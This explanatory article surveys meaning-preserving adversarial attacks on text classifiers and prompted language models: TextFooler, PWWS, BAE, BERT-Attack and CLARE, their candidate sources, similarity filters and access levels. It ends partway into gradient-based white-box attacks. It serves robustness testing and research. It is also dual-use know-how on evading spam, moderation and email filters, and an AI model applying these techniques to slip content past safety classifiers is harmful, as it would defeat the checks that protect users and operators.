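# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers that preserve meaning and grammar

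## What an adversarial example for a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. An adversarial attack edits a correctly classified text to change the program's answer without changing the answer a human reader would give. The edited text is an adversarial example. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model, and an edit, such as replacing one word, a perturbation. In *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

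The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004, about a decade before researchers found the same weakness in neural networks for images. Spammers can use such edits to get past filters, but most published attacks serve as tests. They show developers how a classifier behaves when somebody chooses the wording to break it, which developers can't learn from knowing that it is right on 95% of ordinary texts.

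### Classifiers and test sets

A classifier for $K$ classes is a function $F$ that maps a text $x$ to $K$ probabilities that sum to one. The predicted class, written $\hat{y}(x)$, is the class with the highest probability. A sentiment model for movie reviews has two classes, so an attack on a correctly classified negative review has to raise the probability of "positive" above one half. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, did this to a review complaining of "terrible acting, terrible plot". Their attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The model went from 78.0% confidence in the negative class to 59.8% in the positive one, although readers would still understand "horrific acting" as criticism.

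Most experiments run on the same four English test sets. MR consists of single sentences from movie reviews, IMDB of whole movie reviews, and Yelp of customer reviews of businesses. AG News holds news items, each a title with a short description, on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, trained three victim models on each set and reported these sizes, lengths and accuracies on unedited test texts:

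| Test set | Classes | Training / test texts | Average words | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2 | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 | 79.9% | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| AG News | 4 | 120,000 / 7,600 | 43 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 2 | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 | 89.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |

All four began as ordinary accuracy benchmarks. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2016) used Yelp and AG News to measure the benefit of deeper networks. They are still in use, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, drew 500 texts from each. The page for Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, the source of IMDB, describes its reviews as "highly polar". In the Yelp set, one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive, and three-star reviews are left out. The correct label is therefore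 seldom in doubt before an attack begins. Longer texts also offer more places to edit. To fool BERT, TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, changed an average of 16.7% of the words in MR but only 6.1% in IMDB, or about three words in a 20-word sentence and thirteen in a 215-word review.

Of the victim models, WordCNN is a convolutional network that applies learned filters to every run of three, four or five neighbouring words. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text word by word, in both directions, and keeps a running summary. BERT is a much larger network, with 110 million parameters in the version that Jin and colleagues attacked. Its developers first trained it to predict hidden words, and a user then fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled examples of the task.

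Recent papers also attack prompted language models, which are instructed to name the sentiment or topic and reply in words. Guo and colleagues attacked LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a version of GPT-4o. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3 and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, testing the Qwen2.5 model both with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning. The victim in such a test is the model together with its prompt and the rule that turns the reply into a label, so rewording the prompt creates a different victim. All these language models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, so attacks on them don't show how well the strongest current models would resist.

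### The formal definition

Early papers each had their own idea of a successful attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put these ideas into one form. Take a text $x$ with correct label $y$ that the victim model classifies correctly, so that $\hat{y}(x) = y$. The attack looks for an edited text $x'$ that passes a series of yes-or-no tests. The goal function $G(F, x')$ is true if the model's output is the one the attacker wants. Each constraint $C_i(x, x')$ is true if the edit meets one condition, such as keeping the meaning. The attack succeeds if all of them are true together:

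$$G(F, x') \wedge C_1(x, x') \wedge \dots \wedge C_n(x, x').$$

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, $\hat{y}(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class $t$ in advance and requires $\hat{y}(x') = t$. The two goals are equivalent when there are only two classes, but they differ on AG News, which has four topics. An attacker who wants a business story classified as sports fails if it is classified as world news. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse, so a success rate means little without knowing which goal the attack had.

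Alzantot and colleagues ran a targeted attack on textual entailment, a task in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They aimed to change the prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction". In one case, replacing "runner" with "racer" took the model from 86% confidence in entailment to 43% in contradiction, the highest of the three classes. They attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, so its ordinary errors were not counted as successful attacks.

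Many constraints are matters of degree, and a threshold turns them into yes-or-no tests. Jin and colleagues require $F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X)$ and $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$, where $F$ is the predicted label, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a computed score for similarity in meaning and syntax, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score they accept. They call any text that meets both conditions a "valid" adversarial example. Attack programs need automatic filters like this because no human can approve thousands of candidates during a search. But a computed score is only a proxy for a reader's judgement, and under a stricter definition, an edit is valid only if human readers accept it.

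Guo and colleagues instead treat the task as an optimisation problem. Among all edited texts that fool the model, they look for the one with the highest quality $Q(x', x)$, which combines fluency and similarity to the original, and they may send the model at most $\eta$ texts. An attack under this definition keeps improving the text until it reaches that limit, whereas under the yes-or-no definition it can stop at the first text that passes.

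Both versions assume that the edited text $x'$ keeps $y$, the label of the original text. Nobody has labelled $x'$ itself, so the attack counts any prediction other than $y$ as the model's error. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) frames the problem in terms of the "should-be" output. If an edit changes the answer that a perfect model should give, a changed prediction is not a mistake, and the example no longer serves its purpose. Morris and colleagues found such a case among TextFooler's edits to MR. A sentence that praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became one about a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The test counts this as an error, although most readers would agree with BERT's new prediction.

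### Why invisible noise does not carry over from images

For images, the constraints hardly need stating. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe. Let $x$ be the list of pixel values, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J(\theta, x, y)$ the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher value would make the output worse or better. The recipe moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

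$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

In their demonstration on the image classifier GoogLeNet, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is too small a change to see. They argue that the attack works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for an image with many pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

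Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change "good" by 0.007 as they could a pixel, and the loss has no gradient with respect to a word. A classifier converts each word into a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, but a tiny step from the vector for "good" will almost always end at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker could then choose the nearest real word. Alzantot and colleagues point out that this also fails if it is done to every word, as the image method does to every pixel, because the resulting sentence looks odd to any reader. Any change to the text is also visible to a person who has both versions.

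Besides being visible, a small edit to a text can change its meaning. "The film was good" is one word away from both "The movie was good" and "The film was not good", so a limit on the number of edited words permits both changes or forbids both. For images, a single number $\epsilon$ can define the permitted edits, because it can mark out a region in which everybody agrees on the label. No single number does this for text, so the definition needs a list of constraints.

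Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran a small student-level comparison of attacks on images and text. The gradient attack cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.63% to 1.72% at the largest $\epsilon$ they tried, 0.30 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Noise of that size is visible, but people can still read the digit. They attacked a spam classifier with a fixed series of mild edits, writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. None of the few spam messages they tried passed as legitimate. The comparison doesn't show that the text model is more robust, because they computed the image noise against the model but chose the text edits beforehand. It suggests that preset edits are a weak test and that a text attack has to search for edits that fool the model. TextFooler, which does search, cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%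 on a sample from MR.

### The four families of constraints

Morris and colleagues sort the possible constraints into four families. They illustrate each with an edit that breaks it, applied to the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Family | Condition on the edited text | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | It means the same as the original | "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" |
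| Grammaticality | It is no less grammatical than the original | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | It shares most of its characters with the original | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with "compare" garbled as well |
| Non-suspicion | It looks as if nobody had modified it | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The last edit keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it fails because a reader who knows Shakespeare would suspect tampering, since "gonna" first appears in the written record in 1806. Overlap constraints are the easiest to compute. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Attacks that swap whole words often limit the share of changed words instead. Alzantot and colleagues allowed up to 20% on movie reviews.

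A test need not impose all four constraints, since the right ones depend on the situation it imitates. Someone trying to get a paper past a plagiarism checker has to hand in grammatical text. Someone slipping pirated PDFs past a filter can ignore suspicion, because the people who download the file know it has changed and only want the content. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that fits a kindergartner's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

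The kind of edit also limits which constraints an attack can satisfy. Attacks that use misspellings sacrifice grammaticality and rely on the reader to correct the errors, while those that paraphrase freely sacrifice overlap with the original text. Attacks that substitute synonyms aim to satisfy all four families of constraints but often fail. Morris and colleagues quote TextFooler's change of "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which any reader would find strange, and of "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical.

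### Meaning, label and syntax

An edit can preserve a text's meaning, its correct label or its syntax without preserving the other two, though papers on attacks often claim all three together.

Many attacks constrain meaning because a text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label. Morris and colleagues give the exception of a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. A change in meaning also often leaves the label the same. If "The acting is superb" becomes "The photography is superb", the review makes a different claim but is still positive. A news item that names the wrong team as the winner is still about sports.

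Whether a test must preserve a text's meaning or only its correct label depends on what the test is meant to show. An unchanged correct label is enough to show that the model made an error, but showing that a spammer can get the same offer past the filter also requires the meaning to stay the same. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes preserving semantics "according to the task" and uses only character-level edits, because word-level attacks often change what a sentence means.

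The results of a human study also depend on the question people are asked. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers to label their edited movie reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Morris and colleagues later asked people whether the same attack's edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average was 2.70. The terminology can also be confusing. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an example valid if people give it the original label, even if its meaning has changed, and natural if they do not suspect that a computer has altered it.

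Preserving syntax can mean keeping the original sentence's structure, or merely keeping the edited sentence grammatical. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the structure of the sonnet's line but is ungrammatical. "The critics loved this film" can become "It was this film that the critics loved", which is grammatical and means much the same but has a new structure. Attacks that replace words one by one with words of the same part of speech tend to keep the structure as a by-product. Paraphrasing attacks usually change it, which the grammaticality constraint allows. That constraint judges the edited text's grammar relative to the original's, which is fair to attacks on customer reviews because the originals may already contain plenty of errors.

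### Levels of access

What an attack can do depends heavily on what the attacker can learn from the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Owners auditing their own model have this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Few real adversaries know this much about a private system, but according to NIST, the reason to test with this level of access is that it shows how the system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

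Black-box attackers can only submit texts and observe the classifier's output. In a score-based attack, which many papers call soft-label, they see the class probabilities. Outside testers have this access if the service reports its confidence. TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues both require these probabilities. In a label-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Guo and colleagues consider this the practical case, on the grounds that most real-world APIs (the interfaces through which outside programs use a hosted model) provide no confidence scores. A user who posts a comment and watches whether a moderation filter removes it has the same limited access.

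Losing access to the scores seriously handicaps an attacker. Suppose one swap lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.70. A score-based attacker can see that the swap helped and build on it, but a label-only attacker sees the same label as before.

Each text the attacker sends is a query. Queries cost money, and a stream of nearly identical texts may expose the attacker, so recent label-only papers limit the number of queries per text. Guo and colleagues' limits range from 50 queries for an MR sentence to 1,000 for an IMDB review. Liang and colleagues allow 100 for any text in their main comparison. An owner who tests a model in-house doesn't have to worry about query costs or detection.

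An attacker can also avoid querying the target during the search. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the adversarial example on another model and then tries it on the target. NIST mentions researchers who evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint with the help of a shadow model they had trained. Some methods still query the target to train the other model on its outputs.

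NIST uses the term gray-box for the range between white-box and black-box, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters. Outsiders may be in roughly this position when a company fine-tunes a public model and hosts the result. Anyone who has the parameters can compute the scores, and anyone who has the scores can determine the label, so a model's owner can run every kind of attack against it. An outside tester who finds no adversarial examples using only labels and 100 queries per text has learned only that this attack failed with this much access.

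## Choosing replacement words and filtering out bad ones

An attack that swaps words needs a list of possible replacements for each word, called a candidate set, and automatic filters to discard candidates that would spoil the meaning or grammar. The choice of candidates and filters can determine how robust a classifier appears to be. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran two attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE, against the same AG News classifier. Both take their replacement words from BERT's predictions. BERT-Attack, with a lenient filter on sentence similarity, succeeded on 79% of the texts it attacked, while BAE, with a strict one, succeeded on 14%.

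### Synonyms from WordNet

The obvious source of candidates is a thesaurus. WordNet is a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built an attack on it, usually called PWWS. For a word $w_i$ in a text $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack collects all of the word's WordNet synonyms into a candidate set $L_i$. It tries each of them and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct class the most:

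$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w' \in L_i} \left[ P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x'_i) \right],$$

where $x'_i$ is the text with $w'$ in place of $w_i$. Some of the resulting swaps read well. "Nuclear" became "atomic" in a news item about South Korea, and "hilarious" became "uproarious" in a film review.

But the formula ignores which sense of a word the writer meant. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a review that says "I highly recommend it". When "recommend" means expressing a good opinion, its only synonym in WordNet is "commend". When it means pushing for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools all three and picks whichever most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label, even though only "commend" keeps the reviewer's meaning. A satisfied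 customer wouldn't write "I highly urge it", so a classifier's mistake on that sentence shows little about how it handles real reviews.

PWWS has a separate rule for names. It replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with the name of the same type that occurs most often in texts of the other classes. Ren and colleagues expect this to change the meaning only slightly, but this is doubtful because the rule favours names associated with a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a negative review contained the words "i gave this movie 1/10". The attack replaced the rating with "7", and the classifier's answer changed to positive. The attack presumably used the rule for names here, since 7 is not a synonym of 1/10.

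### Neighbours in a space of word vectors

TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues look for candidates among word embeddings, in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Ordinary embeddings make a poor thesaurus, because "good" and "bad" turn up in much the same contexts and so end up close together. Both attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, a version adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours, and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues takes eight.

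Each word still has just one vector, however many senses it has, so a replacement can match the wrong sense. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler had changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". They also found replacements that were close in meaning but grammatically wrong, such as "a man with headphones is motorcycle" for "is biking".

### Predictions from a masked language model

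WordNet and word vectors ignore the rest of the sentence, but a masked language model uses it to predict words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A list of neighbours for "poor" may include "broke", which is the wrong sense here, whereas a model that processes the whole sentence can offer "terrible".

BAE hides the word behind a mask and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers. BERT then has no information about the word it is replacing, so for "the food was good" it may suggest "bad", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the review. BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *BERT-ATTACK*, leaves the word visible. BERT still assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at that position, and the attack takes the most probable ones. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that if "cat" were hidden in "I like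 the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent, so leaving "cat" visible should keep the suggestions closer to it. This also requires less computation, because one pass through BERT yields candidates for every position, while masking requires a new pass for each word.

Later papers sometimes confuse BAE, which masks the word to be replaced, with BERT-Attack, which leaves it visible. Chiang and Lee reverse the two descriptions. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also describes BERT-Attack as a method that masks and then fills. The confusion may arise because BERT-Attack does use masks earlier, to measure how much each word affects the victim model's prediction.

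The difference shows in the candidates. Chiang and Lee listed 30 from each source for words in the AG News headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". These are some of them:

| Source | For "private" | For "sets" |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | personal, confidential, clandestine, soldier | defines, determines, betting, toys |
| BERT, word hidden | google, ukrainian, baltimore, donald | announced, estimated, predicted, facebook |
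| BERT, word visible | personal, official, independent, billionaire | announces, establishes, begins, draws |

The neighbours mix up word senses, since "private" can also mean a soldier and "set" can refer to a game. When the word is hidden, BERT suggests any word that might appear in a headline. When the word is visible, a few suggestions would work, such as "announces" for "sets", but most are still unusable.

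BERT splits rare words into several pieces. To replace such a word, BERT-Attack combines the top $K$ suggestions for each of its $t$ pieces and ranks the resulting $K^t$ combinations by the probability BERT assigns them. This step lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp after the attack from 7.1% to 5.1%.

CLARE, the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, hides words too, but it can also change the length of the text. It replaces a word, inserts one, or merges two neighbouring words into one. For the phrase "cybersecurity chief", it might replace "cybersecurity" with "surveillance", insert "defense" between the two words, or merge them into "consultant". TextFooler can't touch "cybersecurity" at all, because the word is missing from its vocabulary. CLARE has no fixed number of candidates. It accepts every word $z$ that meets two conditions:

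$$p_{\mathrm{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > 0.005 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > 0.7,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the mask, $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with $z$ filled in, and $p_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the masked language model's probability. According to Chiang and Lee, 42 words pass the probability test on average. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) keeps CLARE's three operations and both cut-offs and concentrates on a better search.

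Fluent insertions can still change a text's meaning. In one of CLARE's examples, a character tries out a magic word "but nothing happened". The attack changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened", which is fluent but means something different.

### What the filters check

The filter that needs the least computation compares parts of speech. A tagging program labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and TextFooler and BAE discard replacements whose label differs from the original word's. "Testify" passes because it is a verb, like "shows". Chiang and Lee note that later versions of TextFooler also let nouns and verbs replace each other. BERT-Attack doesn't check parts of speech, but both it and BAE remove function words such as "the" from their candidates and, on sentiment tasks, look up and remove antonyms.

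A second kind of filter sets a minimum cosine similarity between the counter-fitted vectors of the old word and the new one. This can reject a distant word even if it came from WordNet or BERT.

A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, so a filter can compare the passage before and after the swap. Most attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. One changed word barely moves the vector of a 215-word review, so, according to later papers, TextFooler, BAE and CLARE compare only a 15-word window, with seven words on either side of the swap. BERT-Attack compares whole texts, which makes the same similarity threshold easier to pass.

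A filter can compare each new version of the text with the original or with the version just before the latest swap. The second method can let many small changes add up to a large one. The pseudocode that Jin and colleagues published for TextFooler compares each version with the previous one, although their description refers to the source text. Such drift may help explain why their finished MR examples had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the originals.

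Grammar checkers such as the open-source program LanguageTool count errors, and a filter can reject any edit that adds one. Language models offer a broader check on fluency. Their usual measure is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

which is low when each word is a probable continuation of the words before it. Alzantot and colleagues used a language model in this role. CLARE's probability cut-off does a similar job while it generates the candidates.

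### Thresholds in the papers and in later runs

The settings below come from the original papers and from lists compiled by Chiang and Lee and by Hauser and colleagues. Many later experiments, including those of Hauser and colleagues, run the attacks through TextAttack, a software library with its own version of each attack.

| Attack | Candidates per word | Word-vector limit | Minimum sentence cosine | Other filters |
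|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | All WordNet synonyms; a substitute for names | None | None | None |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 neighbours | Distance up to 0.5 | None | Language-model score |
| TextFooler | 50 neighbours | Cosine of 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in later runs | 0.878, window | Part of speech |
| BAE | Top 50, word hidden | None | 0.8 in the paper, 0.936 in later runs | Part of speech for replacements; antonyms on sentiment tasks |
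| BERT-Attack | Top 48, word visible | None | No figure in the paper; later lists give 0.2, or up to 0.7 depending on the test set | Antonyms on sentiment tasks; at most 40% of words changed |
| CLARE | All above probability 0.005, word hidden | None | 0.7, window | None |

Published figures conflict for three of the six attacks. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report that a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between word vectors balanced variety and similarity. Hauser and colleagues and Chiang and Lee both list 0.5, so a rerun at 0.5 tests a more permissive attack than the original.

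Some of the disagreement may come from the use of different similarity scales. Hauser and colleagues explain that TextFooler's official sentence threshold of 0.841 is an angular similarity, $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. That corresponds to an angle of 0.5 radians and a cosine of 0.878. BAE's two figures may also be a single limit on two scales, since $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and $1 - 0.2/\pi = 0.936$, although papers report both as cosines.

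BERT-Attack's similarity threshold is the hardest to determine, because Li, Ma and colleagues mention one without giving its value. Waghela (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, criticizes the attack for not considering semantic similarity and proposes a gradient-based variant to correct this. Strictly speaking, the criticism is wrong because the attack has a similarity filter, but at a threshold of 0.2 that filter would reject almost nothing.

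### How much the filters hold an attack back

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler with its sentence-similarity filter switched off. BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. The attack also changed fewer of the words in MR, 14.8% instead of 16.7%. However, average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In one sentence about computer-animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off.

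The filter removes some nonsense but doesn't hinder the attack much. Of the MR texts that BERT had classified correctly, TextFooler fooled it on about 87% with the filter and 93% without it. The drop in similarity is weak evidence about meaning, because the same encoder did the filtering and the scoring.

Word-vector filters can bite much harder. Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word cosine of 0.5 to the three attacks that had none and measured their success rates against BERT:

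| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, with word filter | Yelp, original | Yelp, with word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

On AG News, PWWS and BERT-Attack lost about three quarters of their successes. TextFooler already used the same limit and still succeeded on 84.99% of the AG News texts. It draws its candidates from the same vector space that the filter uses, so many of them pass.

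Fluency filters also lower an attack's success rate. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added a filter based on the small version of the language model GPT-2 to TextFooler, its success rate on AG News fell from 56.1% to 23.1%. The perplexity of its successful examples fell from 331 to 145, compared with 63 for the original news items, so even the filtered examples were far from normal prose. When they removed the probability cut-off from CLARE and drew 200 random words as candidates instead, its success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7% and its perplexity from 86 to 163. Removing the similarity cut-off raised the success rate only to 82.4%.

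The classifier stayed the same in all these experiments. An attack's 80% success rate therefore depends on the filters as much as on the model, and two success rates are comparable only if the attacks ran under the same limits.

### An audit of the chosen words

Chiang and Lee tested whether attacks designed to substitute synonyms actually do so. They took 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had produced against a BERT classifier for AG News. For each swapped word, they used a program to estimate its sense in the original text, then checked how the replacement was related to it in WordNet. Of 26,600 swaps, 20.2% used a synonym of the right sense, 75.4% used a synonym of some other sense, and 3.8% used a different form of the same word or a close derivative. A breakdown in their appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the first two shares, but in both sets of figures most replacements are synonyms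 of the wrong sense.

The mismatches can be absurd. In "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides", PWWS replaced "wins" with "profits", "grant" with "yield" and "study" with "bailiwick". In another item, about a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood, it replaced "blood" with "lineage". The average example had more than six swaps, so few can have avoided a mismatch.

For the other sources, Chiang and Lee examined the candidate sets themselves. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News and generated 30 candidates for each:

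| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym of another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Leaving the original word visible produces more synonyms than hiding it, as Li, Ma and colleagues had argued, but both methods produce very few. Counter-fitting also reduces the number of antonyms, as intended. Attacks therefore depend heavily on filters to remove bad replacements, since most candidates are words that WordNet does not connect to the original.

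### Whether the filters catch bad swaps

The same study tested three kinds of filter. For word vectors, Chiang and Lee measured how well the cosine separates synonyms of the right sense from each kind of bad candidate, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The cosine scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words. It scored only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense, because a single vector per word cannot represent the difference. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing. For example, "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than "commend" is, so a stricter threshold tends to keep ungrammatical inflections and reject real synonyms.

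Chiang and Lee tested sentence encoders by replacing between one and ten words in each text with words of a single kind and measuring the cosine similarity within the 15-word window. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their threshold around 0.85 or below. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did, and wrong-sense synonyms were indistinguishable from right-sense ones. Comparing whole texts raised all the values. Two encoders fine-tuned on human similarity ratings were better at detecting antonyms but also had trouble distinguishing right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most encoders never learn to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words.

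BAE's results suggest the same weakness. One version of BAE replaces a word and then inserts another next to it. In attacks on BERT, Garg and Ramakrishnan found that these texts scored higher on sentence similarity than texts with replacements alone (0.917 against 0.871 on MR), yet human raters found them less natural. They took this as a sign that the encoder measures meaning poorly.

LanguageTool did no better with verbs. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. It passed one text in which "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" had become "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". Such misses are a bigger problem when an attack requires a high word cosine, because forms of the same verb tend to meet that requirement. TFAdjusted, a version of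 TextFooler with stricter thresholds and a LanguageTool check, often swapped one verb form for another, as in "turmoil in world oil marketed".

### Is WordNet too strict a standard?

In their audit, Chiang and Lee count a swap as valid only if WordNet lists the new word as a synonym in the right sense. They call this a minimum requirement, arguing that a word that isn't a synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. They did not ask people to judge the large "none of these" group.

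The standard probably undercounts good swaps. Many synonym sets are very small. "Recommend" in its reviewing sense has only one alternative, so a list of 30 candidates for it can contain at most one right-sense synonym, and an average of 0.22 is less bad than it looks. The program that assigns the sense labels also makes mistakes. Some WordNet senses are similar, so a synonym of a related sense may barely change the meaning. And if a test requires only that the correct label stay the same, many words outside the synonym set would work.

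Human ratings support part of this objection. Chiang and Lee found that only 9% of TextFooler's swaps against BERT on AG News were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any sense, or other forms of it. Hauser and colleagues showed raters 100 of TextFooler's swaps in context, and 24% scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives. The samples differ and the second is small, but the gap suggests that readers accept some replacements that a WordNet filter would remove. For PWWS, which takes its words from WordNet, only 13% scored above 5, so choosing replacements from WordNet is evidently not enough to preserve meaning.

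Even allowing for this objection, raters rejected three quarters of TextFooler's swaps, and no reading of "synonym" covers those in the headline it produced from the spaceflight story, "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". Chiang and Lee recommend restricting WordNet candidates to the sense in use and trying encoders such as DiffCSE, which are trained to be sensitive to small differences between sentences. They also advise testing each filter on deliberately bad swaps before relying on it, because an attack that tries thousands of edits will find the filters' weaknesses as readily as the classifier's.

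## White-box attacks that use the model's gradients

Even with a short list of candidate replacements for each word, an attack has too many possible texts to try them all. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, state that a text of $N$ words with $M$ possible replacements for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ edited versions. For a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, that is about $10^{34}$. An attacker who has the model's parameters can narrow the search by using gradients to estimate the effect of every single-word swap at once.

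### What the gradient of a word shows

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the word at position $i$. The gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to that vector, $g_i = \nabla_{e_i} J$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate increases and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient is $(0.8, -0.5)$, the loss rises when the first coordinate increases or the second decreases, and it is more sensitive to the first.

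A small step along the gradient works on images, but it rarely lands on a word's embedding. Suppose the embedding of "good" is $(1.0, 0.2)$ and a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to $(1.08, 0.15)$. The nearest word may well still be "good", so rounding to a real word would undo the step. A much longer step can end up near an unrelated word.

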